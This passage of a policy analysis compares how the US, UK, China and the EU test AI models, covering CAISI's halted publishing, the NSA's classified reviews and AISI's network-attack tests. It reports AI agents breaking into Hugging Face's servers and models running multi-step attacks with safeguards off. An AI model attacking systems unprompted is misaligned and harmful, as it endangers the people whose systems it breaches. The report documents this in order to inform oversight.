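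Most of Buzan's questions have clear answers here. Anthropic declared the threat first, followed by the president and his officials. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) names cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI as what the order protects. The exceptional measures were classified benchmarks, secret rules and an emergency use of export law. The audience is harder to identify. AI companies had to cooperate, but Congress did not vote on the process and the public hasn't seen its rules. This fits Bigo's account better than the original theory, because officials changed who did the testing without first persuading the public.

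### The reported halt in publishing

On June 9 the *Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that CAISI was to continue testing models internally. It also reports that some people in the administration thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, but said the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

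Yet CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments in July. The instruction may have covered only some models, or officials may have made exceptions. Citing press reports, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship, though the president's AI Action Plan had asked for them. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research.

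On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" because, he argued, private laboratories and testing groups build on what it finds. He praised the NSA's expertise, asked that the two agencies work together, and did not object to the NSA's new role (full letter in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

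### Methods without results

NIST still publishes guidance on methods. On November 24 the center released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), which is open for comment until February 22. "SI" is short for super intelligence, and "uplift" means how much AI improves people's ability to do something. Earlier that month NIST published a report on handling AI incidents and a draft classification of attacks on AI agents (NIST, 2026).

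Uplift is important for security because a model can be very knowledgeable and still add little to what an attacker could find on the internet. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, defines an uplift study as comparing people who use AI with a "status quo". Suppose a tester gives 100 novices a harmless laboratory task and only the internet, and gives another 100 the same task with an AI model as well. If 20 in the first group succeed and 35 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The 95% interval is

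1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.122

or about ±12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 27. Even with 200 volunteers, the tester could not say whether the model was a small help or a large one. The result would also be misleading if people in the first group secretly used AI, or if the developer updated the model halfway through. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about problems with such studies, and list shared task libraries and version control among the emerging solutions.

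The method also has peaceful uses, and in March NIST mentioned productivity as another kind of uplift to measure. A company could use the finished guidance to find out whether AI helps its staff, but a hospital won't learn from it whether a newly released model makes the hospital easier to attack.

### A framework that nobody outside could read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. The framework is unclassified, but an unnamed White House official told reporters on August 3 that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to an Axios report quoted in *Complaint* (2026) by the nonprofit group Protect Democracy. The group requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies, and sued four agencies on September 1.

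The group asked for the framework's text, the terms for companies, the names of trusted partners, and the legal authority for the review and for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under the same order to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a program it has not seen, and that companies left out cannot find out why.

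In September the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records, 60 pages in all, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list of withheld records:

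| Record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 |

The exemption the government cited for the framework covers only properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. He may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November.

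Even with this refusal, the 28 messages show that the government was clearing particular customers to use unreleased models, and had started five weeks before it finished the framework. The government said it withheld the customers' names partly because they came from companies' confidential customer lists. Those customers get more time to prepare their defenses, and perhaps an advantage over their competitors. Test results can be shared at no extra cost, but under this system a select group gets most of their value.

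### A director gone within days

CAISI had two directors in the first half of 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, but he was removed within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes an unnamed department official as saying only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The removal is well established, but the explanation for it comes from press reports.

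Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed this, and an unnamed official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

The claim that the center's staff now answer informally to a White House office has weaker support. It comes from two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press on condition of anonymity, and the story doesn't name the office. The White House did not respond to specific questions. An informal arrangement may leave no documents, so the claim will be hard to confirm or refute. If it is true, it matters more than the choice of director, because White House staff could influence a finding before anyone wrote it down.

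### The case for secrecy

A public assessment can help attackers. In July UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. A criminal choosing a model would find this useful, and the developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model within four days. A detailed report on an unreleased American model could do more harm, since foreign intelligence services would learn from it what was worth stealing. Publishing the NSA's threshold would also encourage developers to train models that scored just below it.

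The NSA watches foreign hackers at work, which gives it information that CAISI lacks and lets it base its tests on real attack methods instead of on hacking contests. Such tests would be closer to the danger that officials worry about, which could improve construct validity, the weakest part of most AI evaluations. The NSA also has secure buildings and networks and many staff with security clearances, which would help it protect a model that other governments want to steal.

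Secrecy can also improve access, because a developer may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if the results will stay private. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The need to detect nuclear tests brought seismology far more money around 1960, but the 2026 order has so far brought no comparable sum. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations.

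These are good reasons to keep some things secret, particularly test questions, working attacks and unfixed flaws, but much weaker reasons to hide a seven-page description of a voluntary procedure.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't repeat a classified test or find mistakes in it. CAISI's two scores for GLM-5.2 in July differed by more than the stated error, and readers could notice the discrepancy only because both scores were public. The risk of undetected mistakes is greater when one agency controls every step. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside validation. NIST had similarly trusted the NSA on the encryption standard Dual_EC_DRBG, and outside cryptographers exposed the problem.

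The NSA also has its own interest in the outcome. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore wants to use the same models it a­ssesses for danger, and some of the abilities that make a model dangerous would also make it useful for spying. This is a reason to have someone else check the NSA's judgments, even if it makes them honestly.

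Because the testing process is classified, an organization that isn't a trusted partner may learn what a new model can do only when someone uses it in an attack. The order does mention helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. OpenAI was more open about its own failure. In July its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and within about six weeks OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR published its own analysis the same day. The two reports suggest that people can explain a serious AI security incident in detail without waiting years for declassification.

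Classified work also limits who can take part. Levi and colleagues advise AI companies to prepare to obtain clearances for staff who will handle the tests. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who usually can't get clearances, and academics build their careers on work they can publish. Foreign governments have little reason to accept a result they can't examine, whereas seismologists abroad could use and check the recordings from an American-funded network.

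A publication record gives a testing agency some protection from political pressure. In 1953 the director of the National Bureau of Standards kept his job partly because outside scientists could review the bureau's tests of the battery additive AD-X2 and defend them. Nobody outside the government could review or defend CAISI's test of Anthropic's models in June. The administration shut down the models of a company it was already fighting, then relented after 18 days. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the danger had passed, had never been serious, or had mattered less than lobbying. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight.

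Some harms may get less attention. The order's benchmarks cover hacking, but not biological weapons, discrimination or a chatbot's effects on children. They may not even cover behavior like the Hugging Face break-in, since a test of how well a model can hack doesn't show whether it would attack someone without being told to. Protect Democracy points out that outside researchers can't know whether the government tests for this. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, toward security against attack.

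### Ways to publish part of the results

A government can protect dangerous information without hiding everything connected with it, because different parts of an evaluation carry different risks:

| Information | Main risk of publishing it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the review | Very little | Publish at once |
| Test methods and uncertainties | Developers prepare for the test | Publish at once |
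| Overall results | Attackers learn which models to use | Publish by a fixed date |
| Threshold for special handling | Developers aim just below it | Show to cleared reviewers |
| Current test questions | Models train on them | Publish when the test retires |
| Working attacks on unfixed software | Immediate misuse | Keep secret at least until a fix is in use |

Delayed publication is common in computer security. Researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. An AI agency could likewise publish its test results 90 days after a model's release. A one-year delay would be much less useful, because developers replace their models within months. The deadline should apply automatically, so that an official who wants more time has to ask for it and give a reason. Otherwise a temporary delay can last indefinitely without anyone deciding that it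 should.

NIST publishes the methods of its AI Technology Evaluation but keeps the questions secret. The NSA could do the same by publishing how it chooses and scores tasks, how well skilled people perform on them, and a few old questions. Readers could then criticize the design, but they would still have to trust that the current questions are good.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could check the test questions. Suppose a test has a flaw that each reader of a public report has a 2% chance of noticing. If 200 people read the report independently, there is a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) that at least one of them notices the flaw. Five cleared reviewers with only the same report would have a 10% chance. If they could also see the questions and the logs, and each then had a 30% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance would rise to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A small panel can therefore replace much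 of the lost scrutiny, provided that its members can see everything and don't all think alike.

The government would control the clearances, so it could exclude its critics. An outside body such as the National Academy of Sciences could appoint the reviewers for fixed terms, and the law could let them publish an unclassified opinion, including any disagreement among them. A second cleared laboratory could rerun some of the tests and report how closely its scores matched. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

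Published summaries would be the easiest place to start, because CAISI has already written one. The Kimi K3 assessment states that the model never gained full control of a target in 41 attack-writing tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment also warns that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in. Security managers can use these figures, which don't teach anyone how to carry out the attack. UK AISI publishes similar results from its own hacking tests.

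Officials can choose which summaries to release, and might publish a Chinese model's failures while withholding an American model's. To prevent this, the agency could commit in advance to publishing a short standard form for every model it tests, listing the date, the subjects tested, the main scores and their uncertainties, and a note of anything removed. If the agency withheld a result, the form would still show that it had run the test.

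## Three other national designs: the United Kingdom, China and the European Union

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its own testing center, now called CAISI. The British institute still publishes test results for named American models, but US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop doing so. China's market regulator is trying to make AI testing a branch of metrology, and the European Union has passed a law that many companies can obey only by measuring their systems.

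### Two British laboratories under one ministry

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of DSIT, the science ministry. AISI's civil servants test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping people make weapons, and advise ministers on what they find. DSIT also owns NPL, the metrology institute, which is a company. According to Metrology News' *UK Launches Centre for AI Measurement at NPL to Drive Trustworthy AI*, NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement will develop methods of AI assurance, which are ways to find and reduce the risks of an AI system before it harms a business or the public. It will also sell training and advice and run test beds, partly for startups.

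So OpenAI takes a new model to AISI, while a company whose software reads mammograms might go to NPL. NPL chose this role itself, because it thinks a metrology institute would be unwise to compete with large technology companies or run algorithms on a large scale. It plans to start with examples from medicine and manufacturing, and to offer on-demand checks of particular aspects of an AI system.

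The division leaves a gap for products such as a mortgage adviser that a bank builds on a commercial language model. The adviser is not a weapon, and it has no measuring instrument whose errors NPL could trace. Working out how to test such products falls to NPL by default, although NPL has much less experience with language models than AISI does.

NPL also has much less money for this work. Its center is part of an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, for which the government announced £11 million in September 2025, less than a fifth of AISI's £60 million for 2026/27 alone. Yet the center has the more ambitious economic aim, which Metrology News describes as "a distinct competitive advantage" for Britain. British firms that sell assurance are the most likely to benefit, and a 2024 government survey counted 524 of them. The center is too new for anyone to know whether it helps them.

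### Pay, access, tools and grants

AISI remains part of the civil service but can exceed normal civil service pay by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary salary. In 2025 it advertised one senior grade at £105,000 to £115,000, of which only £55,805 was basic salary, and its top technical grade at £145,000. AI companies pay their best researchers several times that. Still, AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and can offer the allowance to any of them, while the bill before Congress would allow higher pay for only 15 people at the American center.

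The institute has no legal right to test companies' models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies promised access to their models before release, but they decide which version to hand over and how long access lasts. This gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding.

AISI has given away its main tool, Inspect, since May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts:

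1. A dataset of questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers.
2. A solver, which sends each task to the model and may let it use other software or try again.
3. A scorer, which grades the result.

Two laboratories that run the same Inspect file use the same prompts, limits and grading, so if their scores differ, they have fewer explanations to check. METR and other evaluators have adopted Inspect, which makes it a good example of what Tassey meant by infratechnology. American companies can also use it for free, so it does not illustrate national advantage well.

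The institute also funds outside researchers. It announced an £8.5 million program in 2024 for research on AI's risks to society and a £5 million Challenge Fund in 2025 with grants of up to £200,000. It also funds part of the Alignment Project. Grants help to develop outside experts who can later criticize the institute's tests, though researchers who hope for another grant may soften their criticism.

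Some of the best evidence that AISI's testing is useful comes from OpenAI, one of the companies it tests. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed accounts of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some led to fixes. But OpenAI had an interest in appearing cooperative, and it didn't estimate what its own staff would have found anyway. AISI has no equivalent of the TREC study, so the return on its £60 million a year is unknown.

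### The network that lasted one test

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network named Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, this one had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

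| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its simulations before.

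If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². That chance falls below 5% when p is less than 0.78, so the result is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network at least 78% of the time. It doesn't show how often the model could break into other companies' networks, because repeated attacks on one network still give a sample of only one network.

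The setting also favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute disclosed all three. Turning the safeguards off makes sense when the aim is to learn what a model can do, because a criminal may find a way past them. The setup mistake is a more ordinary measurement error. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't remove that error, because a head start may help a strong model more than a weak one.

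Zero Energy can do little more to rank stronger models by whether they succeed, because one model never solved it and the next two always did. Time and cost still separate those two, but a future model that takes two hours could be slightly more capable or far more capable. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The test took five months of skilled work and reached the top of its scale on first use, whereas a reference weight can serve for decades. This is another reason to doubt IFP's assumption that an evaluation will run for years without a major update.

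### "Security" without a publication ban

When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute, he said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team that works with the Home office, the interior ministry, to study the criminal use of AI. What the institute measures therefore changed along with its name, and people who want to know whether a hiring system treats women fairly lost a public body that might have tested it.

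The institute continued to publish, however. In spring 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-stage attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For Zero Energy, it tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the public report followed within two weeks of the launch.

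The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. It helped design the test, and when the results came out it told organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. Britain used an intelligence agency's knowledge of real attackers and still published the test's scores, costs and main flaws. This weakens the argument that American testing had to be secret in order to involve the NSA.

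AISI's openness depends on the choices of ministers and companies. No statute guarantees the institute's independence or requires it to publish, so a minister could stop publication without Parliament's approval. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but only some have had their own public reports. Outsiders can't tell whether the other results were unremarkable, embarrassing to a company or too dangerous to describe.

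The report also had no legal effect. The institute agreed with OpenAI that both Astra models met the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, but OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating and launched it with its safeguards on.

### China's six areas of AI metrology

On May 28, 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued a guideline on building an AI metrology system. SAMR oversees the country's metrology, so this is the clearest case of a government treating AI evaluation as an extension of weights and measures. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) lists six areas. A commentary in the *China Economic Times*, Wei and Zeng's *智库论见丨强化人工智能计量能力建设 夯实产业高质量发展基础* (2026), explains what each should contain:

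| Area | Intended work |
|---|---|
| Foundational support | Measurement standards, reference datasets, test datasets and a traceability system |
| General technology | Measuring computing power, data quality, training costs and energy use |
| Core technology | Measuring perception, language, reasoning, decisions and reliability |
| Technical specifications | Written methods for tests, calibration and stating uncertainty |
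| Metrology service industry | Testing, calibration and certification by public institutes and private firms |
| AI for metrology | Using AI to calibrate instruments and detect faulty readings |

Wei and Zeng make much the same complaint as CAISI's researchers. They write that developers advertise a model's parameter count, its leaderboard rank or a good demonstration, but buyers can't tell from these how well the model will perform at work. As a result, buyers don't dare to use AI or can't choose between products.

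Foundational support is the most ambitious area. According to Tang (2026), in *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities*, the guideline calls for datasets with "top-tier metrological characteristics", standard reference datasets and test datasets. These three tiers resemble the chain from a national kilogram through a laboratory's standards to an inspector's field weights, except that copying a dataset adds no uncertainty, because the copy is identical to the original. The errors are in the contents, such as wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a set of medical scans are wrong, and a diagnostic system gives the right answer for 99% of the patients. If its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, it will agree with the labels only about 97% of the time. A second system that had learned the same wrong labels could score higher while giving fewer patients the right answer.

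The plan also calls for sharing these resources for both training and evaluation, to relieve a shortage of data. Those uses conflict, which is why NIST withholds test data from developers. The guideline distinguishes test datasets from reference datasets, but its value will depend on whether somebody keeps the test sets secret.

The list also includes research on the internal states of AI systems, so China's metrology regulator, like the White House, has decided that interpretability deserves official support.

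### How the guideline fits China's other plans

China's main purpose is to get people to use AI. The State Council (2025) launched the "AI Plus" program, which aims for more than 70% of the country to be using new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, recommits to AI Plus and calls for new calibration instruments, such as ones based on quantum effects. The guideline adds measuring equipment for AI with "independent intellectual property rights" and provides for applying metrology in 14 sectors, including manufacturing, health care and transport.

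It also belongs to a long series of metrology plans. One from 2021 runs to 2035, and according to Beijing News' *在合肥，看见中国计量的最小刻度* (2026), SAMR said in early 2026 that the country had met all its targets for 2025. In February SAMR set out 53 tasks for the year, according to *SAMR Sets 53 Metrology Work Priorities in 2026* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A 2024 national guide to AI standards, available in English from the Georgetown research center CSET, called for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and for Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones.

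Chinese committees can produce standards quickly. On May 8, 2026, the government published a nine-part standard for grading the intelligence of AI-enabled consumer devices, less than a year after approving the project, according to SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026). But publishing a scale doesn't establish that its grades are valid, and a shopper who pays more for a phone with a higher grade needs to know that the grade predicts something useful.

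### What China has funded and what it has announced

Official accounts of the guideline give no budget. SAMR has announced plans to build several research and application centers for AI metrology and to start pilot projects in areas such as health care and market supervision.

An older program is further along. In 2025 SAMR and the industry ministry invited proposals for metrology projects that would help industry. Wang (2026), in *两部门征集2026年度计量支撑产业新质生产力发展项目*, reports that they received 124 applications and chose 10, then opened a second round in August 2026 with AI as one of ten fields. SAMR argues, much as Helmholtz and Siemens did in 1883, that companies can't afford to develop the measurements they need, and that the public institutes that could do it don't know enough about industry's problems.

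The ministries announced the second group of ten projects on November 18. *两部门联合发布十大计量重点攻关项目* (Li, 2026) reports that some of them respond to foreign bans on selling technology to China. Those bans make a stronger case for national spending than the Americans had in 1901, when they were embarrassed to send instruments to Berlin but had never been refused. The case applies mainly to physical instruments, though, since anyone can download the evaluation software Inspect. The ministries promise the projects guidance and support but do not say how much money that includes.

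Shanghai states more precisely who pays. The Shanghai market regulator's *关于征集2026年计量比对项目的通知* (2026) invites proposals for measurement comparisons, the local equivalent of the key comparisons between national institutes, and lists AI among the fields it wants to encourage. The city pays for comparisons that are basic or bear directly on areas such as trade, safety and medical care, and certified local laboratories must take part in them. A second category is open to any field, but the lead laboratory must find the funding. An AI comparison could fall into either category, depending on its subject.

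The service industry exists but is young. GRG Metrology, a large testing company, told investors in October that it already tests datasets, algorithms, language models and robots, but that this business is still small, according to National Business Daily's *广电计量* (2026).

GRG's services include helping companies register language models with the government. China has required registration for many public chatbots since 2023, after a security assessment, so its law creates demand for testing, as Europe's does. Under technical requirements from February 2024, a model is tested on a random sample of at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and it should refuse at least 95% of them. With 300 questions, a model that would refuse only 93% of all such questions has about a one in ten chance of passing. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, so a good score reflects compliance with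 censorship as well as caution about danger.

There is no evidence yet that the guideline has improved a Chinese product or helped a buyer choose one. The most convincing early sign would be a published comparison of how much scores differed when several Chinese laboratories tested the same model.

### A European law that needs measurements

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by their use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, grade students or act as safety components in machines. Before selling one, the company must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets the law. The Act requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the company must state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

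Legislators left the meaning of "appropriate" to harmonized standards, which are documentary standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They remain voluntary, but once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume that it has met the corresponding part of the law. A company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance another way, which is usually harder and riskier.

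In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for ten sets of AI standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties because companies had no standards to follow. They would then begin as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

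Slow committees explain part of the delay, but the committees also had to write rules for measurements that scientists haven't settled. For example, a system that looks for a disease found in one patient in a hundred can reach 99% accuracy by calling everybody healthy. A standard can't set one number, or even one metric, for hiring software, exam grading and machine safety, but it can require each company to choose a suitable metric, justify it and report the uncertainty. That would improve the documentation and might improve the products, but two companies could both comply and still publish accuracy figures that nobody can compare.

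The EU AI Act directs the Commission to work with organizations such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities" to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods. This gives institutes like Germany's PTB a role in principle but no funding.

Outsiders will do less of the conformity assessment than the term suggests. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and education, the company assesses its own system. Some biometric systems, and many medical devices under older laws, need an assessment by a notified body, an organization that a government has approved for this work. The Act therefore creates plenty of demand for measurement, but companies will do much of it on their own products.

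Foreign governments can also shape the standards for a market they don't govern if they send enough capable people to the drafting committees. SAMR announced in November 2026 that the EU had adopted a China-led international standard on AI data quality. National Business Daily's *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026) gives no details of the adoption, and a European standard brings the legal presumption only if the Commission lists it. It also reports that China has published 15 of its national AI standards in foreign languages, including Khmer and Lao, and plans to translate 78 more standards into 12 languages, to make certification cheaper for its exporters.

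### Test sites and the power to inspect

In January 2023 the EU and its member states began funding four networks of testing facilities, for health care, manufacturing, farming and cities. The total is more than €220 million over about five years, roughly half of it from the EU. A company can try a robot on a working farm or run diagnostic software in a hospital before selling it. PTB is a partner in the health network. These facilities are closer to traditional shared infrastructure than anything at AISI, because their customers are ordinary companies. But the number of companies they serve doesn't show whether the tests predicted how the products later performed, or whether the companies would have paid for trials themselves.

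Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is much easier to measure than danger, but it is an indirect guide, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computing. The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods and reduce the risks it finds. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 also agreed, with some exceptions, to have outside evaluators test these models.

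Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties itself. Its options are roughly as follows:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access over the internet or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
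4. It can impose a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU can fine a developer just for refusing access, by up to €600 million if its annual sales are €20 billion. A developer that refused AISI access would risk only bad publicity.

The right to inspect a model is of little use without people who know how to test it. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help evaluating risks including hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. That sum is less than CAISI's budget for one year. Contractors can supply expertise quickly, but the best ones may also work for the companies they would inspect.

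The law also generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. This limit matters for the most powerful models, because a company that used one only in its own laboratory could argue that the Commission had no right to examine it, even if an accident there could harm people outside.

### Money, independence and publication compared

| | Britain | China | European Union |
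|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | One ministry, for both AISI and NPL | State programs, local budgets and testing fees; no total published for AI | EU and national budgets, and companies' own compliance spending |
| Independence | AISI inside a ministry, NPL a government-owned company | State regulators and institutes, with commercial laboratories | Commission both evaluates and enforces; many sellers test themselves |
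| Access to models | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Required for registration of many public chatbots | Required by law, mainly after a model reaches the market |
| Publication | Frequent, but not guaranteed | Plans and standards published, few test results | Standards on sale; evaluations may stay confidential |
| Use of results | Advice to companies, ministers and defenders | Registration, market supervision, wider use of AI | Permission to sell, orders and fines |

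None of the three is as independent as an outside body that can publish against the government's wishes. NPL comes closest in form, with its own management and a century-old scientific reputation, but it handles the least politically sensitive tests. The European Commission has the most to lose from admitting that a test was wrong, because a company could use the admission in court. It also wants Europe to develop more AI of its own, so an American company fined after a poor result will suspect protectionism. Publishing the test's method and uncertainty would best answer that suspicion, but the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and doesn't require them to publish evaluations.

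Companies have less reason to cooperate when they face penalties, which is a problem for both Europe's legal right of access and the proposals for an American regulator. OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased model with its hacking safeguards turned off, and an unfavorable result carried no penalty. Regulators might preserve more of that cooperation by keeping routine tests voluntary and using inspection powers only on companies that refuse.

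The three designs also benefit different parties. Britain pays to test models that American companies build, and publishes the results. It benefits because it has many networks to defend, and perhaps because it gains influence over how others test. China wants measurement to make its own firms' products better and easier to export, which is the nearest modern equivalent of the cheap certificates from Charlottenburg. The EU can make foreign companies pay for measurement as a condition of entering its market, but much of the money will go to whoever is best at testing, which may be an American firm.

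Comparing their performance fairly would require the same information from each: the serious faults its testers found, the faults developers fixed as a result, and the faults testers missed and users discovered later. AISI has published some information about the faults it found, and OpenAI has published a little about the faults it fixed. Information about missed faults would be the most informative, but a testing body has the least reason to collect it.

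## The international network of AI institutes and its joint tests

Britain, China and the European Union each test AI differently, so their officials often can't compare results. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to develop common methods. Its members have since tested the same models together in three exercises. These exercises are the closest equivalent in AI to the key comparisons between metrology institutes, but the members have no agreement to accept one another's results.

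### Ten members and a new name

UK AISI lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The pledges didn't cover joint testing, which the members seem to pay for out of their own budgets.

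In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, where they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Governments can probably cooperate on measuring AI even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

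The American role has been less visible since June 2026, when the White House gave the most sensitive testing to the NSA. In February NIST had promised that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The United States was still a member in July, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance builds on a NIST document and covers how to choose benchmarks, get the best performance from a model and keep logs. But the United States had already taken no part in the second and third joint exercises, both of which ended well before June.

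Other members have stayed active. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak private data during routine work. Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop in October, with 30 participants (春夏冬, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*, 2026). In November, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and five governments outside the network signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which commits them to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public repository. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed it, but the American and Chinese governments did not.

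### Three laboratories, one model

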